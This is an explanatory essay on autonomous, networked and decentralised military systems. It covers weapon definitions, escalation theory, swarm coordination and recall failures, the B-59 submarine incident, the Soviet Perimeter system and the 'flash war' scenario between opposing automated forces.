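# Autonomous, networked and decentralised military systems: technological surprise and unintended escalation

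## What are these systems, and what counts as escalation?

Autonomous, networked and decentralised military systems are forces in which machines select some of the targets, units share what their sensors detect, and junior commanders or the machines themselves decide much of what happens next. They range from a ship's gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile to a group of drones that search an area together. The technology is older than the current debate about it. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a report for SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies armaments, presents a dataset of 381 military systems and traces target-recognition software back to the 1970s. By the early 1990s, Israel had a drone that hunts enemy radars. Diplomats have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional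 Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty on weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects.

Armed forces want these systems for their speed, reach and coordination, and for the manpower they might save. The worry is that the same qualities could surprise an opponent, or the owner, and turn a small clash into a larger war that no government chose. Assessing that worry requires terms for describing both the systems and how conflicts escalate.

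### Autonomy, networking and decentralisation

The word "autonomous" often covers three properties, though a system can have some without the others. In an autonomous system, a machine rather than a person selects the target. In a networked system, units share data, so one can act on what another detects. In a decentralised system, separate units make decisions using local information and messages from their neighbours, instead of a central commander deciding for them.

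The Harpy, an Israeli loitering weapon that attacks radars, is autonomous but largely not networked or decentralised. People set the area, flying time and category of target before launch, as with other weapons of this kind. The drone then flies over the area, detects a radar emitter and destroys it without further human input or data from other units.

Altius drones, made by the American arms company Anduril, are networked but not autonomous or decentralised, at least as the company's chief executive described them in 2023. They share a software platform, Lattice, through which they can recognise targets, track them and coordinate. But one person keeps the choice of target and the decision to strike. When a drone finds a possible target, the operator must still decide whether it attacks, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July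 2026).

Military decisions can be decentralised without electronics. On 19 April 1775, British troops and colonial militia faced each other with muskets on the village green at Lexington, Massachusetts, and somebody fired. Forrest Morgan and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, note in *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) that neither commander had ordered the shot, which began six and a half years of fighting. In practice, any man with a musket who could see the other side could decide to open fire, though neither commander had planned it that way. Modern forces more often plan this kind of decentralisation through pre-delegation, in which a superior authorises a lower commander or a machine in advance to use force if set conditions arise.

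The properties are worth separating because each seems to carry a different danger. If a lone weapon selects the wrong target, it makes one mistake, but a network can spread the same false detection to every unit on it. Under decentralised control, there may be no single person who can call off the attack. A swarm, which is a group of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate and act as one, can combine all three properties, but not if an operator approves every target.

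### Automatic and autonomous weapons

Most of the debate starts from the definition in the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator can watch and override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. A missile that steers itself onto the tank its operator chose is therefore semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its guidance.

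The directive bans nothing on this list. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Its requirements include senior review of some weapons and a general standard that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the weapon and the setting.

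Older automatic defences seem to be a different kind of system. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships, fires at fast objects approaching the ship. Its task is narrow, its targets are machines, and it protects a small space around itself. Boulanin and Verbruggen found in 2017 that most weapons able to find and attack targets on their own were defences of this type. Crews supervised them and let them fire unaided only when an attack left too little time for a human response. Boulanin and Verbruggen knew of only one offensive type with the same ability, loitering weapons.

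Engineers sometimes distinguish automatic, automated and autonomous systems by how they reach decisions. Every autonomous function has to sense, decide and act, and the deciding can be simple or elaborate. A landmine follows one rule, which is to explode if the weight on it lies between two set values. A more capable system also stores a model of its surroundings, which helps it keep track of things its sensors cannot currently detect. A still more elaborate system works from a goal and compares courses of action that might reach it. "Automatic" describes systems like the landmine, in which a fixed input triggers a fixed response. "Automated" usually describes a machine that follows a larger set of rules, so that a person who knows the rules can predict its output. "Autonomous" describes a machine that chooses among alternatives, so that its overall activity may be predictable while its individual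 actions are not.

The two approaches classify the same weapon differently. The Phalanx is autonomous under the American definition because, once its crew switches it on, it can pick and attack targets without them. It would not qualify under the British definition of 2017, which required a system to understand "higher-level intent and direction". The American directive treats supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks as autonomous weapons but exempts them from senior review. Landmines also satisfy something close to the American definition, but the directive does not cover them.

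Even within the American scheme, whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous or autonomous can depend on circumstances. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the swarm then searches the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether it is still attacking a group that a person selected. The swarm may therefore have changed from semi-autonomous to autonomous in flight, without any change to its hardware.

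A system's risk probably depends more on how tightly people have limited its task, area, operating time and kind of target than on its label. A gun that can hit only what flies at its own ship could start a war in far fewer ways than a drone with permission to search a contested coast for "hostile vessels".

### Where the person stands

A second way to describe these weapons is by whether a person is in, on or out of the "loop", the repeating cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. These terms correspond only roughly to the American categories.

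| Position | What the person does | Nearest US category | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Selects or approves the target before the weapon attacks | Semi-autonomous | Altius, as its maker described its use in 2023 |
| On the loop | Watches, and can stop an attack that the weapon began by itself | Operator-supervised autonomous | Phalanx under crew supervision |
| Out of the loop | Activates the weapon and cannot then intervene | Autonomous, without supervision | Harpy |

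One weapon can belong in more than one row. Anduril has marketed the Altius with an operator "on the loop", which implies that the drone could carry out the whole attack while a person supervised, though its reported use has been more cautious. Policy put a person back in the loop, and that policy could change, perhaps without any sign an opponent could see. In 2012 the Pentagon's Defense Science Board thought that grading levels of autonomy was a waste of time because humans supervise every system to some degree. That is a fair point about hardware, but it is less reassuring about supervision in a fast engagement.

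Terms such as "in the loop" describe a person's position in the decision process, but not how much that person understands or has time to check. Someone who approves targets faster than anyone could verify them still counts as in the loop. An essay on The Forge, an Australian Defence website, draws on automation research to argue that people who move from active control to passive monitoring get worse at catching rare errors and tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported the same worry from a hearing in Washington that September.

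This matters most for decision-support systems, software that recommends targets or courses of action to a person who makes the decision. They don't fire anything, so a rule about weapons may not cover them, but their role is growing. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that in April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine that opens the way to more AI in choosing targets. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system, and that the definition should change to include it. This change would cover networked forces far better than a definition built around single drones, but it would also make the category very large, and regulators would need a way to tell a targeting system from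 an ordinary intelligence database.

### Three ways a conflict grows

Morgan and colleagues define escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Because thresholds depend on participants' perceptions, one side can cross one without knowing it exists. In 1995, during NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for one air-defense target because they suited the task, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation.

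The RAND study distinguishes three mechanisms:

- **Deliberate escalation** is escalation that a side intends. In the First World War Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the hope of strangling the British war economy.
- **Inadvertent escalation** follows from an intended act whose maker did not expect the other side to see it as escalation. In 1950 United Nations forces drove north into Korea, and their leaders considered and dismissed the chance that China would intervene. China sent in its army, and the war went on for two more years. Historians long took the approach to the Yalu river, on the Chinese border, as the trigger, but Chinese records later suggested that Beijing's threshold had been the 38th parallel, much further south.
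- **Accidental escalation** follows from an act that the responsible leaders did not intend, such as a malfunction, a navigation error or an unauthorised attack. On 24 August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities for months.

"Unintended escalation" covers both inadvertent and accidental escalation. The idea of inadvertent escalation owes most to the political scientist Barry Posen, who used it more narrowly. *Inadvertent Escalation* (Posen, 1992) is about nuclear war growing out of conventional war. A Stanton Foundation memo quotes his definition, which covers large conventional operations that damage or threaten the main parts of a state's nuclear forces. His case was Europe in the 1980s. NATO would have attacked Soviet air-defence radars and hunted Soviet missile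 submarines in the Arctic for ordinary military reasons, but Moscow might have mistaken these attacks for the start of a nuclear first strike.

Threats can deter a government from escalating on purpose, but they can't prevent escalation that happens because nobody noticed a threshold or a bomber got lost. RAND researchers warn that measures against one kind of escalation can make another worse. For example, putting forces on high alert may deter an attack but also lead to more accidents.

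Real crises mix the categories. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, imagines a third party that hacks a state's nuclear command network. The victim wrongly blames its rival, sees the intrusion as the prelude to an attack, and responds deliberately.

Autonomous weapons make the scheme harder to apply in another way. Suppose a government authorises a naval drone to fire on any armed vessel that comes within two kilometres, and a rival's patrol boat comes that close while avoiding a collision. The drone fires, as it was designed to. Leaders intended the rule but not this shot. The shot is accidental if we classify the act itself, but closer to inadvertent if we classify the order that permitted it. Pre-delegation makes such cases more likely, and investigators who look only for a malfunction will miss them.

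### Crisis stability and second strikes

Whether a first shot leads to more depends partly on what each side expects to gain by striking first. Strategists call a crisis stable when neither side gains by striking first, even if the two governments detest each other.

Whether a government in a crisis prefers to wait or strike first depends on how likely it thinks an enemy attack is and how it values each outcome. Let *P* be the value of a peaceful end to the crisis, *F* the value of striking first, and *S* the value of being struck first, where *P* is best and *S* is worst. If the government thinks the enemy will strike with probability *p*, waiting is worth (1 − *p*)*P* + *pS*. Striking first looks better once *p* exceeds (*P* − *F*)/(*P* − *S*). With invented values of 0 for *P*, −40 for *F* and −100 for *S*, that threshold is 40 per cent. If striking first would also bring ruin, with a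 value of −95, the threshold rises to 95 per cent.

Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, accounts for the change in the numbers from the first case to the second. A state might have this capability because it has submarines that the attacker could not find, for instance. A state without it faces what the RAND paper calls "use-or-lose" pressure. Its weapons may not survive a first attack, so it has reason to fire them early. New nuclear powers usually begin in this position.

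Conventional weapons can put an established power there too, as Posen's submarine example suggests. *Emerging Risks and Declining Norms in the Age of Technological Innovation*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, lists non-nuclear technologies that threaten an opponent's nuclear forces, or that the opponent believes can threaten them, among the growing dangers. The belief is enough to create the danger, because if sensors and drones seem able to track missile launchers, *F* rises for the side that owns them and the other side has more reason to fear an attack. A false warning raises *p* directly.

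The same logic applies below the nuclear level. Morgan and colleagues described American satellites as a tempting first target because US forces depend heavily on them and they had little defence. A networked force's data links are a similarly tempting target if they are both vital and fragile.

### The claims to test

Critics of these systems tend to argue for three things at once, and the evidence for one may not support the others.

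One claim is that these systems will cause technological surprise, meaning a capability or machine behaviour that those affected did not foresee and are not prepared for. It could affect an opponent facing a weapon that works better than expected, or an owner whose weapon does something it never did in testing. The claim is much weaker if most failures turn out to be familiar ones that engineers had already warned about.

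Another claim about these systems is that they make unintended escalation more likely. The extreme case is the "flash war", a hypothetical conflict in which automated systems react to one another faster than people can intervene. The risk has to be compared with that of crewed forces, which have also escalated by mistake, as at Lexington and over London. Some analysts expect these systems to make unintended escalation less likely, because they put fewer of a country's own people at risk.

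The last is that rules arrive too late to prevent either. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the deadline fell in early September. In a letter to the defense secretary a week after the order, the American senator Gallego (2026) asked what would limit the risks if a rapid revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgement. Revising rules too hastily would be a different failure from writing them too late. The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons since November 2012, before the CCW talks began, so the charge has to be that the rules do not keep up with what armed forces field, not simply that nobody wrote any in time.

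## How does a decentralised force decide, and who can stop it?

Commanders can most easily follow a rule requiring them to exercise judgement over the use of force while they can still communicate with their weapons. Armed forces are deliberately giving up some of that communication, mostly for practical reasons.

A remotely piloted drone loses contact with its pilot when an enemy jams the control signal or a hill blocks it, so its designers have to give it something to do on its own. Large numbers of drones are also hard to supervise. If an operator needs 30 seconds to check one drone, checking 100 takes 50 minutes. The Pentagon still wants each operator to control more vehicles. In January 2026 it opened a competition for software that would let one operator direct a mixed fleet, and Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports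 its November announcement that the programme had moved forward. The French arms company Thales has begun flight trials of a swarm directed by one operator, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*. Such software reduces the operator's workload by leaving small decisions to the machines.

Units that received their authority in advance can also keep fighting after an enemy destroys their headquarters. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that China's military newspaper, the PLA Daily, has published at least four articles since July 2026 about giving front-line officers more freedom to act. An October commentary argued that forces in recent wars missed opportunities because troops had to seek approval "level by level". It added that an enemy with accurate long-range missiles can readily locate and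 destroy a large, fixed headquarters.

### Four ways to coordinate a group of machines

Scharre (2015), in *Commanding the Swarm*, described four ways to control a swarm, from most to least centralised. They differ most when communications fail.

| Arrangement | How the group decides | When communications fail |
|---|---|---|
| Central | Every vehicle reports to one planner, which gives each vehicle its task | Vehicles that lose the planner get no new tasks and fall back on a preset action, such as flying home or finishing the last order |
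| Hierarchical | Squad leaders direct a few vehicles each and take direction from a higher controller | A squad can carry on under its leader, but a squad that loses its leader needs a replacement |
| Consensus | Vehicles exchange messages and settle on an answer through votes or bids | The group can still reach an answer, though more slowly, and if the network splits, the parts may reach different answers |
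| Emergent | Each vehicle reacts to what it observes its neighbours doing | Jamming has no direct effect, because the vehicles need no messages |

A central planner can find a good plan quickly, but it needs enough bandwidth to collect everyone's data and send instructions back. Consensus needs less bandwidth but may take many rounds of messages. In an auction, which is one form of consensus, each drone might bid the distance it would have to fly to a target, and the lowest bidder takes the job. Emergent coordination works like a flock of birds, in which each bird adjusts to the ones nearby. Termites coordinate by altering their surroundings as they build, and Scharre suggested that a person might steer a swarm in a similar way, using simulated pheromones that make some places attractive and others repellent.

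When Boulanin and Verbruggen surveyed the field in 2017, military planners seemed to prefer decentralised control for swarms because it copes better with growing numbers and the loss of individual units. Scharre thought the best swarm would communicate when it had bandwidth and decide locally when it did not. This is sensible engineering, but it means that the machines take over most of the decisions when their owner can see least of what they are doing.

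A decentralised swarm can still have supervisors. Every research project that Boulanin and Verbruggen identified had human operators supervising at least part of the swarm. In a 2016 American exercise, one person supervised 13 boats that found, surrounded and harassed another vessel. Scharre imagined several people dividing the work, with one watching the vehicles' health, one setting goals, and one approving high-risk acts such as the use of force. The person who approves the use of force needs a working link to the swarm during the attack. Without one, somebody has to give permission before launch.

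### From Perdix to the swarms of 2026

The best-known early demonstration took place in October 2016 at China Lake, California, where three F/A-18 fighters released 103 small drones called Perdix. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had designed the drone, and engineers at its Lincoln Laboratory adapted it to survive ejection at Mach 0.6 and −10°C. The Department of Defense reported that the drones made decisions collectively, adapted their formation in flight, and were "self-healing", meaning that the group adjusted when drones joined or left. William Roper, the official in charge, said that the swarm had no leader because every drone communicated with every other (5,253 pairs in all).

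Perdix tested whether drones could fly together. The Pentagon's release does not mention the drones choosing targets or anyone trying to jam or deceive them, and Roper's office stressed that people would always be in the loop. Boulanin and Verbruggen pointed out the following year that before armed forces could rely on a swarm, it would have to work against an intelligent enemy using decoys, false signals and electronic attacks, which is much harder than flying in formation on a test range.

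Ten years later, swarms have become larger and more varied, though the public evidence still comes mostly from demonstrations. Liang (2026), in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*, reports an assessment by the Chinese state electronics company CETC that swarms of identical drones can now recover by themselves from losses, broken communications and interference, and can divide tasks among themselves in flight. CETC says work remains on mixed swarms under heavy jamming, small targets in cluttered surroundings, and tactics against an adapting enemy. It also warns that hundreds of drones flying together can look impressive without being effective in combat. These admissions are probably more reliable than the claims about what swarms can do, because CETC has an interest in selling them.

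Other demonstrations point the same way. Hively (2026) reports in *A Chinese team made a big splash with a drone swarm* that the team set a record with 116 underwater drones. In November, Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that American drone wingmen, uncrewed jets meant to accompany crewed fighters, had flown in a formation of several aircraft for the first time and carried out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen found no uncrewed aircraft in use that could serve as a wingman.

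Armies are also practising how to break this coordination. *China's state television airs rare footage of PLA anti-drone laser, microwave equipment* (Feng, 2026) describes a Chinese drill in which crews used lasers and microwave systems to disrupt a dense swarm's formation. Interceptor drones and guns then attacked whatever got through. A swarm in a real war is therefore likely to lose some of its members and many of its links, and its decision rule has to work despite those losses.

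### How a swarm can agree on a mistake

Consensus averaging is one of the simplest ways for machines without a leader to agree on a number. Suppose several drones are watching a ship, and drone *i* holds an estimate *xᵢ* of the probability that the ship is hostile. In each round, every drone compares its estimate with those of its neighbours and moves part of the way towards them:

new *xᵢ* = *xᵢ* + *e* × Σ(*xⱼ* − *xᵢ*)

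The sum runs over the drone's neighbours *j*, and *e* is a small positive number that sets the step size. As long as *e* times the number of neighbours stays below 1, each new estimate is a weighted average of old ones, so the estimates draw together without overshooting. If the links work in both directions, each exchange raises one drone's estimate by as much as it lowers its neighbour's, so the total stays the same and a connected group settles on the average of its starting estimates.

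In a swarm of five drones, four estimate the chance that the ship is hostile at 0.2. A decoy has fooled the fifth drone's sensor, so its estimate is 1.0. The drones settle on the average, (4 × 0.2 + 1.0) / 5 = 0.36. If the swarm's rule is to attack whenever the estimate exceeds 0.35, all five attack, although four would not have attacked alone and their own sensors have detected nothing new.

The problem gets worse if the fifth drone never updates its estimate, perhaps because of a software fault or an intruder. The total of the estimates is no longer constant, because the fifth drone stays at 1.0 while the other four keep moving towards it. Those four can settle only at 1.0. The table gives the estimates when every drone is linked to every other and *e* is 0.1.

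| Round | Four drones, if the fifth updates | Fifth drone, if it updates | Four drones, if the fifth stays at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.280 | 0.680 | 0.280 |
| 2 | 0.320 | 0.520 | 0.352 |
| 5 | 0.355 | 0.380 | 0.528 |
| 20 | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.903 |

A threshold of 0.35 is low for an attack, and raising it to 0.5 would prevent the mistake if the fifth drone updates. If that drone is fixed at 1.0, the higher threshold would only delay the attack by a few rounds. Adding drones has the same limit. If six drones all update, the average falls to 0.33 and none attacks, but a single drone fixed at 1.0 will eventually pull even 99 others up to 1.0. With *e* at 0.01, they cross the 0.35 threshold after 21 rounds.

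This is a problem for one of the main arguments for decentralised swarms. Scharre wrote that such a swarm, having no central controller, "cannot be crippled or hijacked in toto". That is plausible if hijacking means steering every vehicle, but under plain averaging an intruder who controls one drone can set the estimate that all the others act on.

Jamming can also bring back a failure that using more drones had prevented. If it splits the six drones into two groups of three, the group with the fooled drone averages 0.47 and attacks, while the other group stays at 0.2 and does not attack.

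Better designs can prevent these outcomes. Each drone could discard the highest and lowest estimates before averaging, which removes the 1.0 and keeps the group at 0.2 whether or not the fifth drone updates. Designers have to decide in advance how many bad drones to tolerate, because if decoys fool two of the five, discarding one value at each end still leaves an average of 0.47. Drones could also check that a neighbour's estimate moves as the rule requires and ignore the neighbour if it doesn't. Forbidding drones to report certainty would help a little, since a cap of 0.9 would lower the average of the five to 0.34, just under the threshold.

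Separating the averaging from the permission to fire is probably safer still. A swarm could use the average to decide where to look next, but attack only if, say, three drones' own sensor readings had each exceeded a high threshold before any averaging. In the example, only one drone's reading had. A human supervisor also needs to see the original readings. After averaging, all five drones report 0.36, and the supervisor could easily mistake the effect of a single bad sensor for five independent confirmations.

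These safeguards have limits. Signed messages keep out impostors but don't stop a genuine drone with a fooled sensor from sending false readings. Discarding outliers sometimes removes the report from the only drone with a clear view. And if every drone carries the same sensor and software, one good decoy may fool all of them, leaving no outlier to discard.

### Stop orders that do not arrive

Suppose somebody at headquarters notices the mistake and orders the swarm to stop. If each of 100 drones has a 95 per cent chance of receiving the order, five will miss it on average, and the chance that all 100 receive it is about 0.6 per cent. Repeating the order works well when messages are lost at random, but much less well against jamming, because a jammed drone tends to stay cut off.

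The sender may not know which drones missed the order. A silent drone could have stopped, crashed or carried on. Asking each drone to acknowledge the order doesn't fully solve this, because the acknowledgement can get lost too.

Much therefore depends on what a drone is designed to do when it loses contact with its operators. It can continue until someone tells it to stop, or its permission to attack can lapse unless someone renews it. Lapsing permission is much better for preventing unwanted escalation but worse for winning a battle, because any enemy with a jammer can then stop the attack. Since armed forces decentralise partly to defeat jamming, they have a reason to choose weapons that continue. An enemy who jams such weapons in self-defence also prevents their owner from calling them off.

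Emergent swarms are especially hard to stop. If the drones coordinate only by watching one another, the enemy has no messages to jam, but the owner also has no channel for sending a stop order. The owner would have to add a separate receiver, which the enemy could jam, or limit the mission's duration and area before launch.

Stray drones also make it harder for the other government to judge whether an attack was deliberate. If drones attack an hour after two states agree to a ceasefire, the attacker's leaders might have ordered it, a local commander might have used authority he already held, or some drones might have missed the stop order. These look the same to the state under attack. The attacker's government may say it could not reach the drones, but that excuse is worth little without evidence because a dishonest government would say the same. When a force is tightly centralised, its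 opponent has better grounds for assuming that an attack was deliberate, which may be frightening but leaves less room for misreading.

### Delegating to people

Long before drones, armies dealt with broken communications by delegating decisions to people. In mission command, a superior sets the objective and lets the subordinate choose the method. The first of the PLA Daily commentaries that DroneXL describes called this the "basic mode of distributed operations", in which dispersed units without real-time orders should decide for themselves while carrying out their superior's intent.

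Mission command relies on subordinates who understand what their superior wants and why. Scharre's example is the D-Day landings of 1944, when a scattered airdrop over Normandy wrecked detailed Allied plans but left the Germans facing small groups of paratroopers in every direction, which they found almost impossible to counter. He thought that guidance as simple as "run to the sounds of gunfire and shoot anyone not dressed like you" could work. It could work for paratroopers, who would presumably know without being told not to shoot a farmer or a man with his hands up. A machine would spare them only if its designers had thought of these exceptions or had trained it well enough to recognise them.

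The Chinese writers want to limit delegation even to people. Two air force researchers described how Ukrainian troops use Delta, a battlefield software system, to strike without seeking further approval if the target is in their assigned area and a superior has already delegated the authority. The October commentary proposes keeping strategic and campaign-level operations under central command, while automatically giving frontline units extra authority when a threat appears suddenly and withdrawing it when the danger passes. This last idea is the most worrying in a crisis, because it gives local units the most freedom when a mistake could do the most damage. It is doubtful that China will adopt any of this. A Communist Party committee oversees major decisions in each unit, and American analysts doubt that the party will let officers decide.

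A rule that reserves strategic decisions for senior commanders also works only if their subordinates can recognise one. A unit that destroys a radar in its assigned area may not know that the radar's owner also relies on it for warning of nuclear attack. Posen saw a larger version of this danger in NATO's plans.

### Submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 came close to making a strategic decision on board. B-59 was one of four diesel submarines that had left the Kola Bay at the start of the month, each with one nuclear torpedo. American warships were hunting them and dropping practice depth charges as signals to surface. President Kennedy and his advisers had discussed this procedure. But the US Navy did not know that B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo (Burr and Blanton, *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile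 Crisis*, 2002).

The captain, Valentin Savitsky, seems to have held some authority to fire. According to material from a conference in Havana, which Daily Kos (2003) reprinted, his orders allowed him to use the torpedo if the submarine was "hulled", meaning an attack had made a hole in it. This is pre-delegation with a set condition, and he had very little information for judging whether that condition had been met.

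There are two main accounts of what Savitsky did. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept group on board, said the crisis happened while the submarine was submerged. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, he described four hours of pursuit with nearly flat batteries, temperatures of 45 to 50°C in the compartments, and officers fainting from the bad air. According to Orlov, after an especially strong explosion Savitsky, who could not reach the General Staff, ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to make it ready, shouting that the war might already have started above them. Savitsky then consulted two other officers, Vasily Arkhipov and Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

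According to the National Security Archive (2022), which collects declassified records, the worst moment came at night on the surface. When Savitsky climbed the conning tower, he saw searchlights, aircraft 20 to 30 metres overhead and bursts of cannon fire passing the submarine. He believed he was under attack and called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo. He could not get below quickly because a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and calmed him down, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

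The evidence for this second version is weaker than its detail suggests. Much of it comes from a 2012 interview with Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine. When Arkhipov spoke publicly in 1997, he was the only surviving witness from the tower, but he avoided the nuclear question and did not mention his own role. The accounts agree that Savitsky thought war might have begun and called for the torpedo to be made ready, but they disagree on the place, the trigger and whether the torpedo officer heard the order. *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* (Savranskaya, 2005) concluded that unreliable communications and failing equipment might have led Soviet commanders to consider using nuclear weapons more than once.

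Nobody in this episode had all the relevant information. Officials in Washington knew that the depth charges were signals but not what they might provoke. Savitsky knew that his submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, but he did not know whether his country was at war and could not reach the General Staff, which might have told him. A local decision to fire that torpedo at one destroyer might have started a nuclear war.

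A machine in Savitsky's place would have had no Arkhipov and no blocked stairway to stop it, but whether it fired would have depended on how its designers had written the condition for firing. Under the rule about a hole in the hull, it would have held fire because the hull was intact. If it had permission to respond to "an attack", it might have treated the depth charges as one and fired within seconds. It would also not have been exhausted or angry. B-59 seems a better argument for narrow conditions, delay and a second person's consent than for preferring people to machines in every case.

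Moscow did not delegate launch authority equally across its forces that October. According to the National Security Archive, the longer-range missiles in Cuba could be launched only on direct orders from Moscow, and as far as the Archive knows, their commanders could not have launched them without codes from there. Historians still debate whether commanders of the shorter-range nuclear weapons on the island could fire on their own authority. Codes are a much stronger control than a written order that a captain has to interpret under fire, because they physically prevent a launch.

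### Perimeter

The Soviet Union later built Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand", to pass launch authority downwards if the country's leaders died. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* summarises how most accounts say it worked. If the system detected a nuclear attack, it would notify the General Staff and check for a response. If none came, it would transfer authority to local commanders and launch communication rockets that broadcast the order to fire. A drone might treat silence from above as an instruction to carry on or to stop, but Perimeter would treat it as a sign that the leadership was probably dead.

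It remains unclear how automatic Perimeter was. In interviews published in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009), former Soviet officials agreed that people could trigger the command rockets by hand. They disagreed about whether the Soviet Union had deployed a version triggered by sensors for light, seismic shock, radiation or air density. General Andrian Danilevich said that the military had explored such a trigger, found it too dangerous and unreliable, and stopped developing it. Several others said that the Soviet Union did deploy it but would have switched it on only in a crisis. The interviews can't settle the matter because they are recollections, some from officers who might not have known about every programme.

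Perimeter was also meant to have a calming effect, at least according to two Russians whom WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes from a Wired article. By guaranteeing retaliation, it would let leaders wait when a warning was uncertain, without losing their ability to respond. This is a serious argument, but it works only if the system never mistakes something else for an attack. RAND researchers list three main paths to an inadvertent nuclear conflict: a false indication by the Dead Hand, a false alarm from an early-warning system, and the escalation of a conventional war near Russia.

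### The case for a dispersed force

The same reasoning supports decentralisation more generally. If a force has only one headquarters, an enemy has more reason to attack it, and the force's owner may feel pressure to act before losing it. Waiting is less risky for the owner if the force can keep fighting in scattered units.

In the earlier crisis calculation, striking first looked better once the probability of an enemy attack passed 40 per cent. If dispersal halves the loss from being struck first, from −100 to −50, the threshold doubles to 80 per cent. A first strike is also worth less to the opponent if it cannot disable the force.

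This is a good argument, and critics of autonomous weapons should take it more seriously than they usually do. But it depends on units that can act after losing contact, which makes them hard to recall. Dispersal may lower the chance that leaders choose war while raising the chance that a person or machine below them starts one. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 units each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of firing wrongly during a crisis, independently of one another. The chance that at least one does so is about 9.5 per cent. Most such shots would not start a war, but the risk grows with the number of units that have authority to fire.

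States may also decentralise for worse reasons than those in the calculation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that fear of losing a fast conventional war could push governments towards pre-delegation and towards launching nuclear weapons on warning. It predicts that states that doubt their second-strike capability will take more risks with automation than states that trust it. If so, delegation will be most common where leaders are already most afraid of a first strike. However, the article also notes that leaders usually dislike limiting their own options in escalation, which is a reason to expect them to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons even when they delegate much else.

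A government can also disperse its vehicles without dispersing the authority to open fire. Scharre suggested such a mixture, with machines coordinating their own movements while people make the higher-level decisions. Dispersed drones could search, hide and relay data while out of contact with commanders, but hold fire unless someone renewed their permission. They would still be hard to destroy in one blow, but they would miss targets whenever the enemy jammed them. A government might accept that during a crisis but not once the war had started.

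## How could opposing automated forces escalate without an order?

If a swarm attacks by mistake, commanders on the other side might take hours to decide how to respond, and they might accept an apology. Machines with permission to answer an attack could respond before anyone in either capital knows about it, and the first swarm could then respond to them. Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, described the extreme case, a flash war, to Michigan Public (2018) as robots shooting at each other while people scramble "to put a lid back on it".

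### From a false sign to an exchange of fire

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, set out the argument in detail. (Both want a ban on these weapons, which is worth knowing when they describe the dangers.) They start from a severe political crisis in which both governments believe that war could break out. From there the argument runs as follows:

1. Each side keeps a swarm close to the other's, perhaps over a strait or along a border.
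2. At that distance, an attack could destroy a swarm in seconds. Its software therefore has to react within a fraction of a second, by dodging or by firing back before it loses the chance.
3. Something resembles an attack. It could be sun glint that the software classifies as a rocket flame, an abrupt move by the other swarm, or a malfunction.
4. One swarm fires. The other now detects a real attack and replies under its own rules, which prompts another reply.
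5. People are too slow to intervene, and no authority above the two governments can halt both swarms.

Two opposing swarms could escalate after a single mistaken shot, because each would then be responding to a real attack, as its designers intended. An inquiry by the side that was fired on first would find no malfunction in its own swarm, and its government would have good reason to say that the other side started the fighting.

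Altmann and Sauer accept that the mechanism works only when both sides have such weapons, presumably because an opponent without them would respond at human speed.

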